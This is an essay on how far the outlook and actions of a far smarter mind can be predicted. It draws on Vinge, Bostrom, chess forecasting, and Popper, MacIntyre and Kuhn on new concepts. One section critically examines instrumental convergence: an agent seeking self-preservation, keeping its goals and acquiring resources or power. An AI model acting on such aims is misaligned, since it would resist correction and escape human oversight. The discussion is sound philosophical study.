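# How Expanded Intelligence Could Change a Mind's Outlook, and How Far That Outlook Can Be Predicted

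## What the idea says and where it came from

Expanded intelligence is an ability to think far above the present human level, whether in an enhanced person or in a machine built to have it. People have argued about such minds since at least the 1960s, mostly about what they would do. They have less often asked how the world would look to such a mind, and how much of that outlook anyone could predict.

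Suppose an immunologist studies why some people's immune systems attack their own joints, and her intelligence will grow a thousandfold over the next few years, by whatever means. (Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "a thousandfold" here means a gap far wider than the one between her and her cleverest colleague.) Tonight she tries to write a page about how she will see things afterwards. She can easily predict that she will probably know why the joints swell and be embarrassed by her old papers. She has more trouble predicting whether she will still care about joints, or whether dividing the body into an immune system and the rest will seem clumsy to her. By then she may be most interested in a question that nobody in her department has ever asked, and she can't include it on the page because she would need to have thought of it already.

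Intelligence here means the general ability to work things out. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) lists memory, attention and reasoning by deduction and analogy under cognition, along with special faculties such as musical or mathematical ability. He calls a capacity "posthuman" when it greatly exceeds the most that any living person could reach without new technology. The jump to imagine for the immunologist is roughly that large, well beyond what a doctorate provides.

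A person's outlook is the set of concepts through which she sees the world, together with what she values and which questions she finds worth asking. When a patient and her radiologist look at the same X-ray, the patient sees grey smudges, while the radiologist sees a hairline fracture and starts to wonder about bone density. Both have good eyes, but years of training have given the radiologist a different outlook. If a woman writes a page tonight and some day reads it with expanded intelligence, the writer is her present self and the reader is her expanded self.

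### Faster, larger, better in kind

"Smarter" covers several different changes, which don't all affect an outlook in the same way. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) began with speed. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the captors would give the prisoner almost two years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out. He called this advantage "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human-level mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of its thought, packed into an afternoon, would ever add up to one human insight.

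A mind could also be larger, with more memory and more lines of thought running at once. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* contains a similar idea. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three types as speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

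Speed alone could change a mind's outlook considerably. At a million to one, a single weekend would give the immunologist more than five thousand years of thinking, about as long as people have had writing. In that time, ordinary human brains came up with zero, the gene and the limited company. So she could come back on Monday with an outlook her colleagues would need a long time to learn. The dog example raises the suspicion that more time wouldn't close some gaps between minds. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence were implicitly about the fast kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would give the best guesses about the future.

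### The story nobody could write

Vinge came to the problem through fiction. "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory whose link to a computer has raised it to human intelligence. According to the New England Science Fiction Association (NESFA), the chimp mostly wants to read. It goes through the top-secret files out of curiosity, memorises them and runs away, but the authorities catch it. The obvious next question is what the same equipment would do for a person.

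Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, a story about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, and John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Writers can invent characters who think faster than they do, because an author can spend six months devising a solution that the detective finds in six seconds. This method fails for a character whose thoughts the author could not have had in any number of months. Vinge concluded that extrapolating a technology in a straight line had taken him past what he could imagine. He told the magazine Strange Horizons that in hard science fiction, which is meant to respect known science, one can often see how the author has avoided this difficulty. Either superhuman minds do not exist yet, or something in the plot keeps them out of the way, so that the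 story can still be about characters with human-level minds. Later writers named a related condition after him. Under Vingean uncertainty, one is unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve.

Vinge first wrote in print about what he called the Singularity in a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He developed the idea more fully in his 1993 essay, which he presented at a NASA symposium that March. He used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and existing models of the future stop working. He saw several ways this could happen. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely joined to their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human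 brain directly. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

The essay's best-known image is of science-fiction writers who feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place their unknowable beings millions of years away. Now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future, and even a story about travel between the planets seemed to belong beyond the wall. This is thin evidence, since it only records how far ahead some novelists felt they could see, but it describes the immunologist's trouble with her page rather well.

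Vinge then asked how the expanded mind would regard the one it came from. He thought a mind that stayed the same size could not live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop. It would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had grown enough and looked back. In *Singular Visionary* (1995), Kelly's interview with him for *Wired*, Vinge said that a creature a million or a billion times bigger than you are now would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilised egg you grew from. To Vinge, that was beginning to sound like death. Kelly objected that it sounded like birth, and asked whether the egg dies when the person grows. Vinge answered with the example of a thimble of indigo dye, so dark that it looks black. The dye turns a bathtub of water plainly blue, and some blue remains when the bathtub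 is emptied into a swimming pool, but eventually it is a thimbleful in the Atlantic.

The immunologist can leave open the old puzzle of whether her expanded self would be the same person as her present self. She has the same difficulty with the page even if its reader is a successor who merely remembers being her.

In the *Wired* interview Vinge called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable", but three years later he gave a milder version. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did. In his replies Vinge noted that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, whereas this group mostly doubted the unknowability. He restated his position as a conjecture that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively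 less understandable than advances of the past". He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible. He also sketched a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's. It would have extraordinarily good intuition, with vast amounts of sorting and comparing going on below awareness, as most of what happens in a human head already does. If the immunologist became a mind like that, her expanded self might be much easier to recognise than the comparison with dye in the Atlantic suggests.

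### A small region in a large space

Bostrom gave the idea its most general form. By a mode of being he means a set of capacities together with the other broad parameters of a life, such as how long it lasts. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003) he asks the reader to picture the space of all the modes of being that physics permits. Human life, with everything people can think and feel, takes up "a minute subspace" of it. Chimpanzees occupy another small region, and they lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that human biology is any freer of limits, so people may be just as badly placed to understand the concerns of a radically enhanced human. (Whether the comparison with animals holds is in dispute, since people have language and chimpanzees don't.)

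Bostrom allows that posthuman concepts may be expressible in human sentences. He compares the obstacle to the one that stops a person from visualising a 200-dimensional hypersphere, or from reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. His *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003) uses twenty dimensions instead. The library is a problem of size, which a larger memory would solve. People already understand the hypersphere in one sense. A circle is the set of points for which x² + y² equals r², and the 200-dimensional version has 200 squares on the left-hand side. A student can learn to calculate with it in an afternoon but will never be able to visualise it. The examples therefore show that intuition has limits, but they leave open whether there are concepts that no human could learn even through symbols.

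The boldest part of the idea is that some values may lie beyond human reach, just as much of what makes human life rich lies beyond even the cleverest chimpanzee. Bostrom's short web page *Posthumanism* calls this "a modest and plausible conjecture". To answer the worry that such values would be no concern of ours, Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you exactly when you would want to want it if you knew it fully and were thinking about it as clearly as possible. On this view, the immunologist might already have values she has never felt drawn to, because she lacks the faculties to become acquainted with the things she values. Gaining intelligence would then uncover part of what she cares about, whereas on other views it would replace it.

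Bostrom also tries to describe what an enhanced life would be like. In his 2008 essay, you first get a clearer head, discover how many of your beliefs you had never examined, and play the saxophone instead of watching some of your usual television. By your 170th birthday, you talk to your friends in a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no unenhanced person could have, and you listen to music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is better than bad Muzak. He concedes that the ability to imagine this life concretely then "trails off". He describes the early stages in detail but the later ones mostly through comparisons and placeholders, so the reader learns that the music is wonderful but not what it sounds like.

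### Unknown, unconceived, ungraspable

The things missing from the immunologist's page lie at different distances from her.

Some things are merely unknown to her. She can ask the question but doesn't have the answer. For example, anyone can understand the question of how many coins are in the jar on the kitchen shelf, say what would settle it, and make a guess. The cause of her patients' swollen joints may be unknown in this way.

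Others are unconceived: she lacks the concept but could learn it. Someone watching football for the first time sees the ball go into the net, the crowd rise, and the referee disallow the goal. She can't wonder whether the striker was offside, because she doesn't know there is an offside rule. A friend could explain it in a few minutes. Until then, the referee's decision seems senseless to her, and she isn't aware of a specific question she needs answered.

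A concept is ungraspable if no human could ever learn it. Any example has to come from another species, because explaining the concept to a human would show that it wasn't ungraspable. A dog can live for years in a mortgaged house and know it well, but no amount of training will teach it the idea of a debt secured on property. The lack of human examples makes it easy to assert that some concepts are ungraspable and hard to argue about whether they are. Much writing on superintelligence makes this assertion on the basis of examples that show only unconceived concepts.

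The statement "We can't know how a superior mind will see the world" therefore combines several claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false. One is that the present self cannot predict, step by step, what the expanded self will do. A chess beginner cannot predict a club champion's moves either, yet they share every concept the champion would need to explain them.

Another claim is that the expanded self's concepts are hard to foresee, sometimes even when its actions are easy to predict. A patient with a sore throat may know that the doctor will prescribe penicillin without knowing what a bacterial cell wall is. A much stronger claim is that an unexpanded mind could not learn some of the expanded self's concepts even with the expanded self there to teach them.

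The claim about values is that the present self cannot tell what the expanded self will care about, or perhaps cannot judge whether she is right to care about it. Two sisters with the same schooling and the same concepts can still disagree all their lives about whether money matters. So the immunologist could in principle foresee every concept she will acquire and still not know whether she will want to keep curing people.

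## Predicting what a smarter mind will achieve without predicting what it will do

The clearest argument about how little people can know of a superior mind concerns its actions. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the timeline in *Chess and Informatics*. If one of its programmers could have predicted its move in any position, she could have played those moves against Kasparov herself and done as well as the machine. None of the programmers could play chess nearly that well, so none of them could have predicted all its moves.

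Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website that explains ideas about AI, gives the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

The argument assumes that anyone who can predict a move can also make it. That is true in chess but not in tennis, where a coach may know exactly where the champion will serve and still be unable to serve there. The argument also assumes that a move has the same result whoever makes it. That is true in chess too, but a head of state's threat has a different effect when a clerk repeats it word for word. So the argument is strongest for pure thinking, where the only obstacle to copying a smarter agent is not knowing what it would do.

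*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would then be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so she can't accurately predict its decisions. The proof only rules out predictions that are right every time. Someone could still predict nine decisions out of ten correctly without contradicting it, and Yampolskiy allows that people can do better than chance.

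There are other exceptions. When Deep Blue's king is in check and it has only one legal move, a child who knows the rules can predict that move with certainty. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for people to play perfectly, so even the best possible machine can only draw against them, and its play needn't puzzle anyone. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds the condition that the machine must have no way to act outside the game. If it could send a radio signal offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, it would be playing in the real world, which is much more complicated.

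A reader of the entry on Vinge's Principle raised a subtler exception. Deep Blue was a program, so in theory a person could work through its calculations on paper and get its exact move. That is correct but impractical. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a minute, day and night, would need nearly 70,000 years to find the move. The principle therefore applies to predictors who lack the time or the machinery to redo the smarter agent's thinking. If the immunologist's expanded self were only a faster version of her, her present self could in principle retrace any of its thoughts, given enough time.

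Being hard to predict doesn't prove that a program is clever, either. It may surprise people because it searches among options that they handle badly, even if it is worse than they are overall.

### The same forecast of the move, the opposite forecast of the result

You can believe that a chess player is strong without being able to guess his moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, illustrates this with Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr G. A weak player trying to predict either one's moves can only look for the best move she can find, so she makes the same prediction for both. Her specific belief about Kasparov is that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for him.

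Yudkowsky's example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't tell whether he will turn left or right at the next junction, but you are confident enough of arriving to get into the car. You need to know that he wants you to catch your flight and can find the way, but you don't need to know which part of the city you are starting from.

Some readers thought it unremarkable that we can predict what a smart agent will achieve without predicting what it will do. In *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, one pointed out that we can predict that about half of many coin tosses will be heads, even though we can't predict any single toss. Another reader had earlier made a similar point about pinball, where the ball's path is hard to calculate but the ball ends up in the hole.

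A thought experiment about a player called RandomBlue illustrates the difference. Suppose a beginner has no idea which of White's twenty legal first moves Deep Blue will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%. Her forecast is uninformative but well calibrated, since exactly one of the twenty moves will happen. At every later turn, she again divides the probability equally among the legal moves. RandomBlue chooses each of its moves at random, using the probabilities she would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position.

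She now makes the same forecast of each player's next move. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, which will soon put its queen where a pawn can take it.

She should also react differently to surprising moves from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks absurd to her, it chose that move after comparing it with the alternatives, so the move is probably better than she thought and her position worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she learns only that its random selection produced a bad move.

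The contrast doesn't depend on the forecaster being a beginner. Suppose a master makes the forecasts and puts most of the probability on good moves, but leaves 1% at each turn on moves that lose a piece. Over forty moves, RandomBlue will make at least one of those blunders about a third of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Deep Blue would hardly ever make one. The master left 1% on those moves because she wasn't sure they were blunders, but RandomBlue plays them 1% of the time even when they are.

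These expectations can only sit side by side in a predictor with limited computing power. In principle, a forecast of every move already contains a forecast of the result. The probability of any complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability that Deep Blue wins is the sum of those products over all the games that it wins:

P(win) = Σ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The beginner uses the same move probabilities for both players, so this sum gives both the same chance of winning. If she could carry it out, she would see that her move forecasts contradict her belief that Deep Blue will win. With enough computing power, she could correct her forecasts by working out which moves were good and predicting those. But if each side makes forty moves and has about twenty options each time, there are roughly 10¹⁰⁴ possible games. She can't do the sum, so she bases her forecast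 of the result on other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record or what she knows of its design. This is the exact form of Vingean uncertainty, in which her belief about the result goes beyond what she could ever work out from her beliefs about the moves.

For coins and pinball machines, unlike chess players, combining the odds of each step gives the right answer. Someone who knows that each coin toss has even odds can calculate the odds for a hundred tosses. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader replied that the odds at each fork are all you need to know about a pinball machine, but that to predict Kasparov's result you need to know he is trying to win.

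A comparison with a thermostat is harder to dismiss. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room for months without knowing when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The same reasoning works for the friend with the car. So this type of forecast requires a system that adjusts what it does until it reaches a target and a forecaster who knows the target, but the system doesn't have to be a superior mind.

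### How much confidence a gap in skill can buy

Chess players have a formula for predicting results without looking at any moves. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with rating A who meets a player with rating B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A is 400 points higher, the power of ten is 10⁻¹ and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points makes it 1/1.01, or about 0.99. (A score of 0.91 needn't mean 91 wins in a hundred games. It could be 82 wins and 18 draws.) As the gap widens, the weaker player becomes less able to guess the stronger one's moves and more certain of losing.

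The formula gives much less certainty about the result when the gap in ability is small. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, or 0.58, which corresponds to a gap of fewer than sixty points, and six games are too few to measure even that precisely. The year before, Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine by 4 points to 2. Yampolskiy writes that all Deep Blue's developers could predict was that it would try to win, "and win it did". They had good reason to expect it to beat a club player easily, but they could not be confident that it would beat Kasparov. A smarter agent may well fail against an opponent or a problem near its own level.

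A chess program's skill also changes how people predict its moves. Masters could once explain a program's play by its habits, such as moving its queen too often. These explanations stopped working as programs improved, according to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. A master guessing a modern program's next move can do no better than to look for the best move, so the most useful thing she knows about the program is that its goal is to win.

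### Where a forecaster could get the goal from

The rules of chess define the goal, but a forecaster has to find the goal of a new kind of mind some other way. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to do this.

One is design. If the builders of a superintelligence can give it a stable goal, anyone who knows what they intended can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the smarter it is. In an earlier comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom took this further and suggested listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives, because the world would probably settle into whichever state maximizes one of those values. Such a forecast depends on the builders' engineering and on their knowing what they want.

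Another basis for prediction is inheritance. If somebody makes a digital mind by copying a human brain in fine detail, the copy may have the original's motives and may keep some of them after its intelligence has grown. Bostrom advises caution, since the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt those motives. The immunologist is an easier case at the start because nobody has to copy her, but enhancement could still corrupt her motives.

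The last approach is to look for aims that would help with almost any goal. A forecaster who knows nothing about a mind's final goals can still guess that it will find energy useful.

Bostrom denies that high intelligence brings particular goals with it. If it did, none of this would be necessary. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. (Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.) On this view, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom admits small exceptions. A very stupid system may have no room for complicated goals, and a clever one with an urgent desire to be stupid might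 not stay clever for long.

In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung reports an objection from the philosophers Müller and Cannon. Even humans can step back from their goals and ask whether those goals are reasonable and morally defensible. A mind that generally surpassed humans would presumably be better at this too, and might abandon a goal such as counting grains of sand.

Bostrom replies in his paper that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which needn't include any sensitivity to what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy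 it.

This protects the thesis by making it narrower. Armstrong also defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Müller and Cannon's point still matters for a mind whose whole understanding has grown, including its ability to criticise its own aims, which is the kind of mind the immunologist hopes to become. The orthogonality thesis implies that a brilliant mind with pointless goals is possible, but she can't infer from it how likely she is to become one.

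### Aims that suit almost any goal

The last of Bostrom's routes rests on what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. An agent that wanted only to count grains of sand, and placed no value on its own survival, would still usually have to survive to finish the count.

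The thesis needs qualifying, because more intelligence isn't always worth what an agent must give up to get it, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals often won't sacrifice the rest for something that serves one of them. To predict that a mind will seek power in ways that harm everyone else, a forecaster has to show that it cares very little about the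 harm, as well as that power would be useful to it.

The best available reply is partial. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines an agent whose goals are unknown to the forecaster, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If the agent is offered two menus, and the longer one contains everything on the shorter one and more, then the longer menu includes whatever it would have chosen from the shorter one and may also include something it likes better. The agent is therefore more likely to take the longer menu, whatever its goals are.

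Tarsney also proves that this reasoning has a limit, since real options rarely include one another so neatly. His proof needs only three outcomes, such as being served fish, lamb or risotto. Suppose one restaurant lets you rule out a dish and then serves you one of the other two at random. A second lets you favour a dish, which you then get with probability 3/5, while the others have probability 1/5 each. A diner who dislikes lamb and is equally happy with the rest will be satisfied every time at the first restaurant but only four times in five at the second. A diner who likes only lamb will get it half the time at the first and three times in five at the second. No ranking of the restaurants by power can therefore predict where both diners will do better without some knowledge of their tastes.

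Tarsney also considers scruples like Thorstad's. An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think a dislike more likely than a liking, and so should still expect some tilt towards power. That seems right for a stranger, but it is much less useful for predicting Thorstad, because his colleagues already know that he doesn't rob banks. Tarsney thinks convergence is most predictive for agents that have a good chance of nearly absolute power, and perhaps not very predictive for agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

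Bostrom says that even where the thesis holds, we can predict that a superintelligence will pursue the convergent aims but not which specific actions it will take, because it could find ways to pursue them that wouldn't occur to anyone. A forecaster may expect it to want energy without knowing whether it will build reactors or use physics that nobody has discovered.

### When there is no board and no final score

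To make any of these forecasts, the forecaster must know the goal and be able to describe the result, but the means can be unfamiliar to her. In an example from Arbital, people in the eleventh century want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. They could still predict that a cleverer builder would make the house cool, because they could describe that result.

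Many of the immunologist's questions are also about outcomes. If her expanded self still wants to cure swollen joints and is able to, she can predict that fewer people will have them, even though she wouldn't understand the methods tonight.

She also has to decide whether to go through with the expansion, and computer scientists have studied a version of that decision. An agent that builds a smarter successor, or rewrites itself, has to approve the design without knowing what the new version will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call it Vingean reflection. The agent can't check a list of future actions because it isn't clever enough to write one. As Arbital explains, it can refer to those actions only in general statements, with words such as "every" or "some". It might try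 to establish that every action the successor takes will be one the successor has shown to serve the goal. But the goal in that statement has to be written using only the concepts the agent has before the change.

For a chess program, those concepts are enough. Checkmate means the same to a beginner as to Deep Blue, even if strong programs also use concepts that players have never named. The immunologist's page is about her outlook, which isn't a goal her expanded self will pursue and has no equivalent of a winning position. She could be quite sure that her expanded self will succeed at whatever it attempts and still be unable to write anything about what it will attempt or how it would describe its success.

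Inheritance does give her some basis for prediction. Human minds lie close together in the small region that Bostrom assigns them. Someone who saw the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. The immunologist will start inside that region, with a particular person's memories and attachments. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, that evolved intelligence has values built into it, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs in order to survive and flourish. The objection is weak, because the thesis concerns every mind that could exist, including minds that never evolved, but the argument is a rather good reason to expect some continuity in an expanded human.

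So she can reasonably bet that her expanded self will care about her patients at first, a bet she couldn't make about an arbitrary machine of equal power. The bet becomes less reliable with every change to her mind, and it assumes that her values can survive a change in the concepts they depend on.

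## Why new concepts cannot be foreseen from old ones

The immunologist could prepare for that change if she could list tonight the concepts she is going to acquire. The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument that nobody can write such a list, though his subject was history. He opposed what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a scholar can work out what comes next. A blogger writing as naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper admitted there that his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was "a poor method", and said that he had since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation runs as follows:

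1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. Popper argued that anyone who could say today what people will first know tomorrow would already know it. He also claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

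Popper's reason is weaker than it looks because it doesn't rule out well-founded guesses, which fall short of knowledge. A patient waiting for a biopsy result can predict that by Friday she will know whether the lump is malignant, and she may guess the answer correctly on good grounds. Mathematicians were confident that Fermat's last theorem was true long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so they correctly predicted a piece of future knowledge before they had it.

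Knowledge also influences some parts of history more than others. Someone in 1900 who had never heard of antibiotics could safely have predicted that families in 2000 would quarrel over wills. Popper accepted this, and said his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the outcome.

### The wheel and the gap in the table

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre recast the argument as one about concepts, which is harder to rebut. Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and his companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, he has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and in doing so he invents the wheel himself, which leaves nothing to predict. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept makes no sense. Guessing takes less evidence than knowing, but the guesser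 must still have the concept. People could guess that Fermat was right because they understood what he had written.

A prediction by the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev looks like a counterexample. When he arranged the known elements in his periodic table, he found gaps, and in 1871 he described in detail the element that belonged below aluminium, which he called eka-aluminium. Paul Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered it four years later and named it gallium.

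| Property | Eka-aluminium, as predicted | Gallium, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic mass | 68 | 69.723 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 6.0 | 5.91 |
| Melting point | low | 29.76 °C |
| Formula of the oxide | Ea₂O₃ | Ga₂O₃ |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.88 |

This was a superb prediction, but every entry in it uses a concept that Mendeleev already had. He knew what elements, densities and oxides were, and he could estimate the values roughly from the neighbouring elements, so he could describe gallium before anyone had discovered it. He did much less well where the table had no gap. It had no column for the noble gases, and he added one only in 1902, after he had accepted the evidence for helium and argon. In 1904 he proposed that the ether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light, consisted of elements lighter than hydrogen. Nobody has ever found such elements, and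 the special theory of relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, does not require an ether.

Inventions that people imagined before they could build them raise a different difficulty for MacIntyre. People talked meaningfully about flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. Like the eleventh-century people who wanted a cool house, they could describe the result without knowing the means. The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted "something that moves heavy loads without dragging them" without inventing the wheel.

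The argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who already has the concept. A visitor from a country with carts could predict that the village would soon have wheels, and a chemistry teacher knows which concepts her class will have by June. Popper's proof doesn't rule out either prediction, because it concerned a predictor's own future results. A superintelligence might likewise know what the immunologist will be thinking next year. But if it explained a concept well enough for her to write it down, she would have learned the concept early rather than predicted it.

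An observer can predict that some new concept will come without predicting which one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and found no difference between them. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide it, whereas Einstein dropped the ether. A well-informed observer in 1890 could have bet that something was wrong with the physics of light, but she could not have worked out from the experiment what would replace it.

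More data of the same kind may not help. Djajadikerta gives the example of the physician William Farr, who mapped deaths from cholera in London's 1849 outbreak and found that they fell steadily with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air collecting in low places, but the low districts were also close to a contaminated river. Djajadikerta argues that a machine trained on Farr's records could have predicted where the next outbreak would be worst but could never have come up with the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded such a thing. That claim is probably too strong. In 1849 the London doctor John Snow argued that people caught cholera by swallowing something passed from the sick, often in drinking water. He had never seen the bacterium, but he had worked out how it travelled by combining ideas that every doctor had.

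Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore support only a narrow claim, which is close to a truism. If a person lacks a concept and cannot build it from concepts she has, she cannot say in advance what it is, because saying it would mean having it. She may still know that something new is coming, roughly where, and what it will have to explain. How much the claim matters to the immunologist depends on how many of her future concepts she could build from her present ones. The wheel is a poor example for judging this, because MacIntyre's forecaster described it in Stone Age words.

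### When the old words will not do

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientific revolutions regularly make old words inadequate. He called the theories before and after a revolution incommensurable, a term from geometry for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains, a theory's terms get their meanings partly from one another, so several tend to change at once. Ptolemy's astronomy classed the sun, but not the earth, as a planet. Copernicus reversed this, though astronomers kept using the word "planet."

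Mass shows the problem more exactly. For Isaac Newton, the mass of a body was the amount of matter in it. A body had the same mass at every speed, and when two bodies joined, their masses added up. Now throw two one-kilogram lumps of clay at each other, each at six-tenths of the speed of light, and suppose that they stick together, come to rest and lose nothing to their surroundings. Newton's theory gives a lump of two kilograms. In Einstein's theory the energy of each moving lump is larger than its energy at rest by the factor

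γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²) = 1 / √(1 − 0.36) = 1.25

where v is the speed of the lump and c is the speed of light. The final lump keeps all that energy, and because a body at rest has energy E = mc², its mass is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 kilograms.

Newton's word "mass" could be translated into Einstein's terms in two ways. Rest mass, the mass a body has when it is standing still, doesn't depend on speed, but its total rises from 2 kilograms to 2.5 in this collision. Relativistic mass, a term from older textbooks, is rest mass multiplied by γ. Its total stays at 2.5 kilograms, but it changes with speed. Newton's mass was supposed to be the same at every speed and to keep the same total in a collision, and nothing in Einstein's theory does both.

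Newton had no reason to distinguish an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. For a one-tonne car at motorway speed, the two differ by about five billionths of a gram. Someone in 1700 could have written the words "mass at rest", but readers would have seen no point in adding "at rest". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held in his later work that some statements of a new theory are nonsense in the older vocabulary, and that scientists can make and understand them only after someone has introduced the theory.

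The two theories can still be compared, because one predicts that the clay will have a mass of 2 kilograms, the other predicts 2.5, and weighing it on a good enough balance would show which is right. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, reports that Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought the two concepts of mass were too different to be compared at all. That can't be right about the clay, and Kuhn himself repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories were incomparable. The philosopher Howard Sankey argues in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* that people can compare the content of two theories even when the words lack the shared meaning that a translation would need.

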